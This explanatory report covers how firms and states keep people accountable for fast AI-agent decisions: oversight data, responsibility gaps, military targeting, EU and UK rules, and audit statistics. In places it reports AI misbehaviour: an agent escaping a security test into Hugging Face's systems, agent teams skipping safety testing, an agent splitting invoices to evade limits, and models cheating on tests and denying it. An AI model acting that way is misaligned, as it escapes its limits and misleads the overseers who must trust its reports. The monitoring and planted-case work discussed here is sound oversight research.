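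Organisations are under pressure to patch software quickly, whatever happened at the NSA. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier. Testing each patch for as long as before would take roughly eight times as much work, and attackers can use AI to find the same flaws.

How long to test a patch depends on whether installing it late or installing it untested would do more harm. Suppose a patch has a 1 in 200 chance of crashing every computer it reaches, and a firm would lose $2 million if all its computers crashed. Patching them all at once has an expected loss of $10,000. Trying the patch on 5 per cent of them for a day first cuts the expected loss from crashes by $9,500, to $500, provided the fault appears within the day.

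The trial also leaves the other computers open to attack for another day. In an invented example, an attack would cost the firm $5 million. If the chance of an attack that day is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss from the delay is $5,000 and the trial is worthwhile. If attackers are already using the flaw and the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $50,000, and the firm should patch at once or run a much shorter trial. The risk of waiting equals the risk of patching without a trial when the chance of attack is about 1 in 500. Even an urgent patch rarely justifies skipping the trial entirely, because the expected loss from an hour's delay is only a fraction of that from a day's.

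*Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) reports a milder proposal from Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, who wanted to discuss with companies how they might warn customers before large upgrades. A warning lets customers postpone other changes and have staff ready, so they can detect and stop a failure sooner, though it doesn't make the patch itself safer.

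### Watching an agent at work

Limits and halts do not determine how well people supervise an agent while it works. The best evidence on this comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people used Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share rose to more than 40 per cent.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops. Anthropic concludes that, with experience, people switch from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

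The news site The Decoder, however, wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". An increase from one turn in 20 to one in 11 is large in relative terms, but it leaves 91 per cent of turns uninterrupted. That might be appropriate if nothing went wrong in those turns.

Part of the increase in interruptions may come from the switch away from approving each action. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting, while a user who has switched approval off can only interrupt. The same person could object to the same actions as before and record more interruptions. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more guidance, and that the product made new users approve actions by default. People who disliked the agent probably gave up long before their 750th session, so the experienced group may differ from the beginners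 in other ways.

Users' reasons for interrupting also suggest that many interruptions had little to do with safety. In 32 per cent of cases users were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Claude sorted these reasons, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from reading the sessions to check its sorting.

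The figures count against the idea that experienced users stop paying attention altogether, since users who never looked would have no reason to interrupt more often. But the figures can't show whether users interrupt the right turns. Approval also looked like supervision, but when Anthropic planted dangerous commands, most testers let them through. A similar experiment for monitoring would plant a harmful action in an automatically approved session and record how many users stopped it and how long they took.

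The time taken matters because the agent works quickly. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a user who looked away to answer an email could miss all of it. The longest one in 1,000 turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people watch a screen closely for that long, and an agent can do a great deal in that time.

People also seem to be less involved in harder tasks. When agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models worked on the simplest tasks, a person appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of their actions, compared with 67 per cent on complex tasks. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

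A supervisor who reacts late can usually still get the damage undone, because so few actions appear irreversible. But at Anthropic's rate of 0.8 per cent, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day takes eight irreversible ones. Monitoring is a poor safeguard for those eight, but they are few enough for a person to approve beforehand.

Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action, and should ask whether they are in a position to intervene. The evidence on approval supports the first half of this advice. The second half needs a test that a firm can fail, such as stopping a planted error within five minutes, or "in a position to intervene" could describe anyone with a screen and a stop button. (Anthropic sells the agents that such rules would slow down.)

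### Agents that stop to ask

An agent that stops itself cuts the time to detect and stop an error to almost nothing. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic trains its models to ask for clarification and takes the pattern as a sign that Claude can partly recognise when it is uncertain.

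Most of the questions were about the work rather than danger. Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of cases, to gather test results in 21 per cent and to clarify a vague request in 13 per cent. It stopped to seek approval before an action in only 11 per cent. In another 12 per cent it asked for passwords or other access. These requests need particular care because a user who wants the job finished may hand over more authority than the mandate allows.

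Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may account for some of the stops. A firm can measure how well its agent chooses when to ask by testing it on the firm's own cases. The wholesaler might give its agent 100 test invoices, ten of which it should question. If the agent questions 20, including eight of those ten, it has caught 80 per cent of the problems but would have let two bad invoices through. It has also asked 12 needless questions, which at five minutes each take an hour of the manager's time.

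Those two are the reason to keep the other controls. An agent asks when something in the case makes it uncertain, so it won't ask about a forged invoice that looks normal. Knight's eighth server had no way to flag uncertainty at all. Asking also protects the firm only if the agent waits for the answer, so under the mandate, no reply counts as a refusal. A payment queried at two in the morning may therefore be late unless someone is on duty to reply.

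## Keeping a person answerable for fast decisions

Suppose the wholesaler's agent pays a forged invoice at two in the morning. The finance manager is the agent's accountable owner, but she is asleep. A night-shift clerk has ten seconds to stop the payment, and software has selected the facts on his screen. Each circumstance makes it harder to hold the right person accountable, as a philosopher, an anthropologist and two economists have described.

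### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) started from the ordinary view that people deserve blame only for what they could foresee and control. The maker of a conventional machine can usually foresee what it will do, but a machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that it cannot fairly blame anyone for some of the harms they cause.

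Critics reply that somebody usually had control earlier. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which an AI agent escaped from an internal OpenAI security test and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days, and nobody had directed them step by step. But OpenAI had instructed the agent to pursue advanced hacking, made it less likely to refuse such tasks, and relied on containment that failed. People made those choices and can answer for them, even if they did not foresee this break-in.

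That reply is weaker when a firm took every reasonable precaution and the agent still did harm. The usual answer is that whoever deploys a system should accept liability for it. Employers are already liable for many of their employees' mistakes, even when the employer is not at fault. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) proposed that a person of sufficiently high standing should accept responsibility in advance for what an autonomous weapon does.

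Whether this closes the gap depends on what responsibility is for. Liability compensates victims and gives firms a reason to take care. But agreeing to pay doesn't make anyone blameworthy, and Matthias was asking whether blame would be fair. Accountability in Bovens's sense requires less than blame does. The finance manager can explain a payment she never saw, provided she set the limits and knows how they worked. So a firm can appoint someone to explain and someone to pay even when nobody deserves blame.

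DeBardeleben thinks the appeal to liability is "partly right". Penalties don't deter an AI agent directly, so he wants firms to turn their liability into preventive controls and reviewable evidence. He also argues that the process that proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame and so protect the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. While Matthias worried that nobody could fairly be blamed, Elish worried that people would blame somebody anyway, often the nearest operator, who had little control.

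In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and had stopped putting a second operator in its test cars. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

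Investigators found that Vasquez had been watching her phone, so she was not simply a scapegoat. They also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. The case still fits Elish's idea because only Vasquez faced criminal punishment, although Uber had made most of the choices that left her as the last safeguard.

Experiments partly support Elish. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control. When only one made an error, people mostly blamed that one, whether human or machine. When both did, people blamed the machine less.

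Excusing operators altogether would remove a reason for them to pay attention. It is fairer to match the blame to the control each person had. For example, a night clerk should answer for ignoring an alarm he had time to act on, but if he had only ten seconds and an unreadable screen, whoever set those conditions should answer for them.

### Formal and real authority

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explained how a boss can keep the right to decide while a subordinate makes the decisions. In their model, the boss learns which option is best with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. A boss who knows the best option chooses it. A boss who doesn't will accept the subordinate's proposal, as long as their interests are close enough. The subordinate therefore has real authority in a share of cases equal to

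(1 − *E*) × *e*

Suppose the payment agent always has a proposal, so *e* is 1. With five minutes per case, the finance manager works out the right answer herself 60 per cent of the time, and the agent in effect decides the other 40 per cent of cases. With 30 seconds, she works it out only 10 per cent of the time, and the agent's share rises to 90 per cent. She signs every payment in both situations. Aghion and Tirole list urgency and an overloaded superior among the conditions that shift real authority downwards, and a fast AI agent tends to produce both.

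Dessein showed in a model that letting a better-informed agent decide isn't always bad. Aghion and Tirole found that human subordinates who are closely checked put less effort into finding good projects, because they expect the boss to overrule them. An AI agent doesn't react this way, so a manager can inspect its proposals as closely as she likes without reducing its effort.

Whoever chooses the options may have more influence than whoever picks among them. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, points out that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still give final approval. Some of that authority belongs to the vendor, whose training steers the model towards certain values. Park gave AI models 20 business decisions with two options each and varied the circumstances to see whether their recommendations would change. After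 this training, Meta's Llama model changed its recommendations much less readily than before, and leading commercial models were at least as rigid.

Some of that rigidity is useful, because a firm does not want a system that users can prompt into making unsafe recommendations. But the manager remains responsible for her decisions even when someone else has narrowed the range of options, and better prompts may not widen it. She can at least run a test like Park's herself before relying on the system. If it recommends paying suppliers in full no matter how weak their claims are, her approval adds little unless she considers more than the recommendation.

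### What an accountable owner needs

Naming an owner for a mandate doesn't help if that person can't control the agent. The owner needs enough authority to change or withdraw the mandate, even when a sales director wants faster payments. She needs information from sources other than the agent, such as audits and complaints from suppliers. She also needs to be able to recognise a bad decision and know how the agent tends to fail. Finally, she needs the power to stop the agent at once, either herself or through someone on duty, without asking permission.

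Firms are most likely to forget that the person who answers for an AI agent's decisions needs time to review them. If reviewing samples and exceptions takes three hours a week for each agent, someone responsible for 12 agents has 36 hours of review a week on top of the rest of her job. She will skip most of it, while still being named in all 12 mandates as the person accountable.

A firm can check an owner's authority by asking what happened the last time she paused an agent. If she had to spend a week justifying the pause, she will probably hesitate next time. Where an owner lacks something she needs, the firm should supply it or give the role to someone more senior who has it. The drawback of moving the role upwards is that a chief executive, for example, has plenty of authority but may know little about invoices.

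### What the record must hold

In *AI on the Frontline*, the political scientist Sarah Kreps (2025) proposes that every AI-assisted military recommendation include the time, the model version, the thresholds in use and the supporting evidence. These details document the system fairly well, but after a bad decision an auditor also needs to know what the approver could have known and done.

Suppose the agent recommends paying a disputed $18,000 bill in full, and the manager approves. A month later, the auditor finds that half the goods never arrived.

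| Part of the record | Entry | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate in force | Version 3: the agent must ask before settling any dispute above $8,000 | The agent was right to ask |
| Evidence shown | The invoice and the agent's summary, without the delivery note | The manager could not see the shortfall on her screen |
| Options left out | Pay half now and query the rest | The software had generated the right answer and dropped it |
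| Time taken | 40 seconds, with 22 cases waiting | She had little chance to ask for more |
| Who could have intervened | The manager, or the duty treasurer until the bank's 5 pm cut-off | Nobody checked during the three hours before the money left |

The auditor would probably blame the manager if her signature were the only evidence. Even with the full record, the manager would have to explain why she approved a large settlement without asking for the delivery note. But whoever designed the screen and whoever let 22 cases pile up would have more to explain.

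Software should write the record as events happen and store it where neither the agent nor the approver can edit it. An explanation that the agent generates afterwards is weak evidence, as the Replit incident showed. The options left out are the hardest to record, because the agent may never have generated the right one. The firm can reduce this problem by always showing a few standard alternatives, such as paying part of the bill or holding the payment.

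The time a manager takes to approve a case can also mislead. If she approves a 30-page file in 40 seconds, she probably didn't read it. But taking ten minutes doesn't show that she read it, because a manager who knows that the system is timing her can leave the case open while she does something else.

### Ninety seconds to authorise a strike

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, tells the story of an officer who must decide whether to attack a target that an AI system has recommended with a confidence score of 0.94. An allied country supplied the model, and allied intelligence staff whom the officer has never met spent 16 hours studying the target. The officer has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal adviser has 30 seconds to advise. The strike goes well, and the officer spends six months wondering which standard applied.

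Australia's allies describe the human role in different words. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", British policy refers to "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control", but Australia was not among them. An article in The Cove found no published Australian doctrine that turns any of these phrases into a procedure for the officer making the decision.

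The underlying law varies less. The officer must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive for the military gain, and take precautions. Courts ask what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time, so the result neither excuses a reckless decision nor proves that a decision was reckless. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. Less is feasible in 90 seconds than in a day, but what was feasible in the 16 hours beforehand also counts.

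An AI recommendation does not lower this standard. The 0.94 may measure only how well the target fits a pattern, not the chance that attacking it is lawful. Even if it means that 94 of every 100 such identifications are right, the chance of at least one mistake among the seven targets on the officer's list would be 1 − 0.94⁷, or about 35 per cent, assuming all seven had the same score and their errors were independent.

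If independent verification takes five minutes, the ratio of the decision window to the review time is 0.3. By Ghanem's reasoning, an action with a ratio that low should go ahead without review only if it is easy to undo or check. Nobody can undo a strike, so the staff have to finish verifying the target before the window opens. If they haven't, a reasonable commander lets the target go. The Cove's article ends by reminding officers that they can say no.

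It also offers five draft procedures for units to try:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and any warning about the data, and the commander acknowledges each one.
- Staff flag recommendations that rest on doubtful data or a recently updated model, which triggers more documentation and a later review.
- A second officer must agree to strikes above a set level of risk.
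- The legal adviser asks five set questions.
- The unit reviews AI-derived strikes afterwards and sends the results up the chain of command.

The legal adviser's first question, whether the target is lawful on the evidence held independently of the AI, is probably the most valuable. But five questions in 30 seconds leave six seconds each, so the answers have to be ready in advance. Reading out the model's name improves the record but doesn't make the target any more certain. The second officer may miss the same error as the first if both are looking at the same screen. Nobody has yet published a trial of these procedures.

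Kreps wants armed forces to standardise how they act on confidence scores. In her example, staff could act immediately on a high score, a medium score would require human review, and a low score would require more information. Common thresholds would stop two allied units from treating the same alert differently. However, an enemy who learns how to produce a high score could trigger action without review, so the top category is better suited to actions such as moving a sensor than to a strike.

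Time limits can also come from habit. +972 Magazine reported in 2024, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that staff had approved targets from an AI system called Lavender after very brief checks. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* repeats a reported figure of 20 seconds per check and warns that such tools can narrow a commander's options while the commander remains "nominally in charge". The Israeli military disputes the reporting and says its systems assist human analysts rather than replace them. If the reports are accurate, the important question for accountability is who decided that 20 seconds was enough. There may be time for a proper check when a target is at home overnight, and a superior who imposes a shorter one should answer for that choice.

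### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes. It has detailed oversight rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including many that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Software that pays a wholesaler's invoices would probably not be classed as high-risk.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies that supply high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and bring it to a safe halt. The supplier must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action, but two qualified people must normally confirm an identification made by a remote biometric system, such as facial recognition,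 before anyone acts on it.

Article 26, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires organisations that use the systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. These requirements nearly match the list of what an owner needs, but they do not mention time separately. Recital 73 to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that systems should help overseers decide whether, when and how to intervene.

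Neither article applies yet. The European Union amended the Act in 2026, postponing both to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards.

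Systems on the market before those dates are exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A firm that installs a recruitment system in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without meeting Article 14.

The Act also leaves room for a moral crumple zone, because it requires overseers but does not require a firm to name one senior person who answers for the system as a whole. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that firms often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A chart shows who reports to whom, including the night clerk, but it does not show who answers for the system.

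### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban with exceptions, such as explicit consent or necessity for a contract. If a firm relies on either of these exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

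A firm might try to avoid the ban by having an employee sign each decision. The Court of Justice of the EU made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay, argued that it only produced a score and that the lender made the decision. The court rejected this and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it (National Law Review). It relied on a factual finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

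In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court found that the agency held real authority. The judgment therefore matters to companies that sell AI recommendations as well as to those that act on them. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so it applies even if nobody objects.

The judgment gives no percentage at which reliance becomes "strong". A lender that follows the score 95 per cent of the time might be rubber-stamping it, or reviewing each case properly and usually agreeing. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, a reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A record of the evidence shown to reviewers and the time they took would help a lender prove that they do this.

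The European Commission has proposed making automated decisions easier. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, found that an early compromise text appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced, but they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Until the two agree on a new law, the present Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment stand. (Britain relaxed its own version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.)

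### Named managers in British finance

Britain's Senior Managers Regime comes closest to requiring an accountable owner. It began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise that manager personally, but only if it shows that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

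The TSB case shows how a person can be held answerable when technology fails. In April 2018 the bank moved its customers to a new computer platform run by a sister company, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not made sure that the bank got enough assurance that the sister company was ready. TSB had already been fined £48.65 million.

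Abarca had to answer for how he had checked a supplier's assurances, which was within his control. The regulator did not expect him to have prevented every fault in the software, which he had not written. The same test would suit the owner of an AI agent. She could defend herself by showing that she had tested the agent, set sensible limits and acted on warnings, but not by saying that the vendor had called it safe.

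A test of reasonable steps avoids much of the responsibility gap because it does not require a person to have controlled each action. It also places responsibility on people well senior to the night clerk. But managers may spend time collecting documents to prove they took reasonable steps instead of reducing the risk.

### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

Firms increasingly divide work among several AI agents, which can leave nobody checking the work as a whole. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues) found that a team of agents could act less safely than one agent running the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

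In one task, agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No design could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95 per cent, at $4,000 each, would already cost an average of $1,080 across all 100. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

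In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the sepsis detection rate of the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about five for the remaining two. When the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A firm therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from the model's capability or from the team's results on another task.

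Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because others are present. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software. When they found it would harm patients, they were less likely to try to fix it and often treated the problem as outside their assigned part.

The table shows how much each arrangement raised the share of sepsis cases caught compared with an ordinary team, averaged across the models. The last column shows how much of that gain was associated with more testing, noticing and fixing.

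| Arrangement | Gain in cases caught, in percentage points | Share linked to testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 62% |

One of the coding agents was the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. The manager agent wrote a document setting out what the whole system had to achieve. This document seems to have made the agents more cautious without making them test more. Using both the safety lead and the document was the most reliable arrangement. Neither telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety nor having agents review one another's work closed the gap on the sepsis task.

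The evidence that diffusion of responsibility *caused* the gap is weaker than the evidence that the remedy works. An AI model labelled the agents' behaviour after seeing how each run had turned out, which may have influenced its labels. On the news task, the behaviour consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the models were Anthropic's. The remedy also has a drawback, because software that catches more sepsis cases treats more patients and costs more.

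Suppose the wholesaler uses one agent to read invoices, another to match deliveries and a third to pay. Each agent could do its part correctly and the firm could still pay the same bill twice. The study suggests giving one agent the job of testing the whole process and the power to correct it. But the firm still needs a person who answers for the combined result, in addition to anyone responsible for the individual parts.

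Keeping a person answerable becomes harder when the agents come from different companies. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that the liability rules now being drafted assume a single agent and are already out of date in practice. Until the law addresses this, the wholesaler can require each vendor to name someone who will explain its agent's actions and provide the logs. The finance manager would still be responsible for the payment process, because no vendor sees all of it.

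## Widening or narrowing the limits on evidence

If the payment agent goes a few months without a known mistake, the sales director will probably ask the finance manager to raise its limits. The best cap calculated earlier was a fixed figure based on an assumed bias, and a record of real payments is a good reason to revisit it. People often widen an agent's discretion informally, as experienced Claude Code users did when they let more sessions run without approval. A manager who has to defend the change afterwards needs to know how strong the evidence from those payments is.

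### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose each payment goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* payments in a row are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after *n* independent cases with no failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, a run of *n* correct payments would happen less than one time in 20.

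| Claim about the failure rate | Clean cases needed | Working days if staff check all 300 payments a day | Working days if staff check ten a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 | 30 |
| Under 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 | 300 |
| Under 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 | 3,000 (about 12 years) |

The last column is usually the realistic one, because a payment counts as clean only if somebody has checked it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends checking any claim that a treatment caused no harm by asking how thoroughly anyone looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The wholesaler may not discover a double payment until the supplier's statement arrives a month later, so last week's payments shouldn't count as clean yet.

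With one error in the record, the bound is about 4.7/*n*, so the firm needs some 47,000 cases instead of 30,000 to support a claim that the error rate is under 1 in 10,000.

A clean record may take too long to collect when disasters are very rare. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) applied this reasoning to American roads, where about one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they are at least that safe. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night, more than 12 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* that test driving alone cannot supply enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

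### Why small payments say little about large ones

Suppose the agent has made 30,000 payments, only 60 of them above $8,000, and staff have checked them all and found no errors. The bound on the error rate is 1 in 10,000 for payments in general, but 3/60, or 5 per cent, for those above $8,000. The expected loss could therefore be as high as 20 cents on a typical $2,000 payment and $500 on a $10,000 payment. Specialists in drug safety also apply the rule separately to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

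The agent has no record of paying more than $10,000, because its mandate requires it to ask first. The manager can build that record without risking money. For each invoice over the limit, she decides what to pay before she sees the agent's proposal, and the software records whether the two agree. If two such invoices arrive a day, she will have 300 comparisons after 150 working days. If the agent was right in all of them, its error rate on invoices of that kind is probably below 1 per cent.

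The 30,000 payments may also provide less evidence than their number suggests because they are not independent. If they came from 300 suppliers who sent 100 invoices each, a quirk in one supplier's paperwork could affect all 100. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same group. With a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 10.9. The record then provides as much evidence as about 2,750 independent payments, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 900.

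A bad record on small payments is a good reason not to raise an AI agent's spending limit. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports this argument about AI agents in general. If an agent splits a $12,000 invoice to get round a limit, the firm has little reason to expect it to behave better with a $120,000 one.

### Random audits and planted cases

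Auditors can get more from the same hours by checking every large payment and a random sample of small ones. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* quotes a Swedish study that included all the large hospitals and a random selection of the others. The researchers expected preventable harm in about 5 per cent of admissions and calculated that 2,000 records would let them estimate the rate to within one percentage point. The wholesaler could check all payments above $8,000, which is less than one a day, and ten others. Software should pick the ten at random, because staff would tend to pick payments that look odd and miss errors that look ordinary.

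Random audits find common faults fairly soon but rare ones very slowly. If the agent starts to get 1 payment in 100 wrong, ten audits a day have a 95 per cent chance of finding an error within 30 working days, by which time the agent will have made about 90 bad payments. If it gets 1 in 1,000 wrong, a 95 per cent chance of finding an error takes over a year of audits. Audits are therefore good for deciding where the limits should be, but a poor way to stop a fault that is already losing money.

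Auditors can miss errors too. If they spot only half of them, finding none in a sample of 3,000 is no stronger evidence than finding none in a perfect check of 1,500. The firm can test auditors on known errors, as it does approvers. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute did this with the AI monitor they used to detect cheating by other models. They ran it on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand, estimated how many it missed, and treated the cheating rates it produced as lower bounds.

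Auditors should check an agent's payments against bank statements and delivery records rather than rely on the agent's own account. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in the UK institute's cybersecurity tests cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

Random samples rarely contain the cases that worry a firm most, so it has to plant some. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds opportunities to cheat to a standard set of programming tasks, so that software can detect when an agent takes one. The wholesaler could do the same in its test system with forged delivery notes, repeated invoice numbers and bills that are easy to split. If the agent refuses all 300 of 300 forged invoices, it probably misses fewer than 1 in 100. If 1 in 1,000 invoices in live use is forged, that implies fewer than 1 bad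 payment in 100,000 from forgery. Establishing that figure by sampling ordinary payments would have taken the firm decades.

That figure holds only for forgeries like the planted ones, and a fraudster will look for a different kind. An agent can also pass a test without the skill it measures. NIST, the American standards agency, describes agents that solved evaluation tasks by finding information they were not supposed to have, such as a published solution. The firm should regularly write new planted cases and keep them where the agent can't read them.

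### Narrowing at once and widening slowly

A firm should narrow an agent's limits as soon as something serious goes wrong, and widen them only after a long clean record. This is mainly because one failure is much stronger evidence than one success. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that an agent errs on 1 payment in 10,000, and a 10 per cent chance that it errs on 1 in 100. Auditing a correct payment barely changes her view, because an agent with either error rate nearly always pays correctly. An error is 100 times more likely at the higher rate, so finding one cuts her confidence that the agent has the lower rate from 90 per cent to about 8. She would then need 463 clean audits to get back to 90 per cent, which would take more than nine weeks at ten audits per working day.

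The possible losses are unequal as well. If she narrows the limits and the agent is working properly, some suppliers wait longer and she has more to review. If she leaves the limits unchanged while she investigates and the agent is faulty, it can send out up to $900,000 a day under its mandate.

She should write the triggers down beforehand. Otherwise, people will argue about whether an error was serious while the agent is still making payments.

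| Trigger | Immediate change | Condition for restoring the limits |
|---|---|---|
| A payment reaches an account that is not on file | The agent stops | Staff have found the route, closed it and tested the fix |
| A planted forgery gets through | A person approves every payment that relies on that kind of document | The agent refuses 300 new forgeries of that kind |
| Auditors find two errors among a month's 200 random audits | The limit per invoice halves | Staff have found the cause, and 300 audits in a row are clean |

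Widening limits slowly holds back good agents, because they also make mistakes. Suppose an agent errs on 1 payment in 1,000, which the firm considers acceptable. If a single audited error halved its limit, this would happen about every 100 working days, and the 300 consecutive clean audits needed to widen it again would take 35 days on average. The agent would spend about a quarter of its time under a tighter limit than its error rate warrants. Requiring two errors in a month before halving the limit would reduce this to about 3 per cent, but the firm would then be slower to react to an agent that had got worse.

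Narrow limits also send more cases to the manager, who is likely to miss more errors as her load grows. The trigger should therefore restrict only the kind of payment that went wrong, if staff can identify it. If staff find that an alarm was false, for example because the auditor misread a delivery note, they should restore the limits the same day and keep the slow route for agents that really failed.

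### Dixon's adaptive weight

The triggers above move an agent between a few fixed limits. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a continuous adjustment, in which an organisation combines the AI's recommendation with one from an established process that it has already validated:

*u*ᴱˣᵉᶜ = α*u*ᴬᴵ + (1 − α)*u*ᴿᵉᶠ

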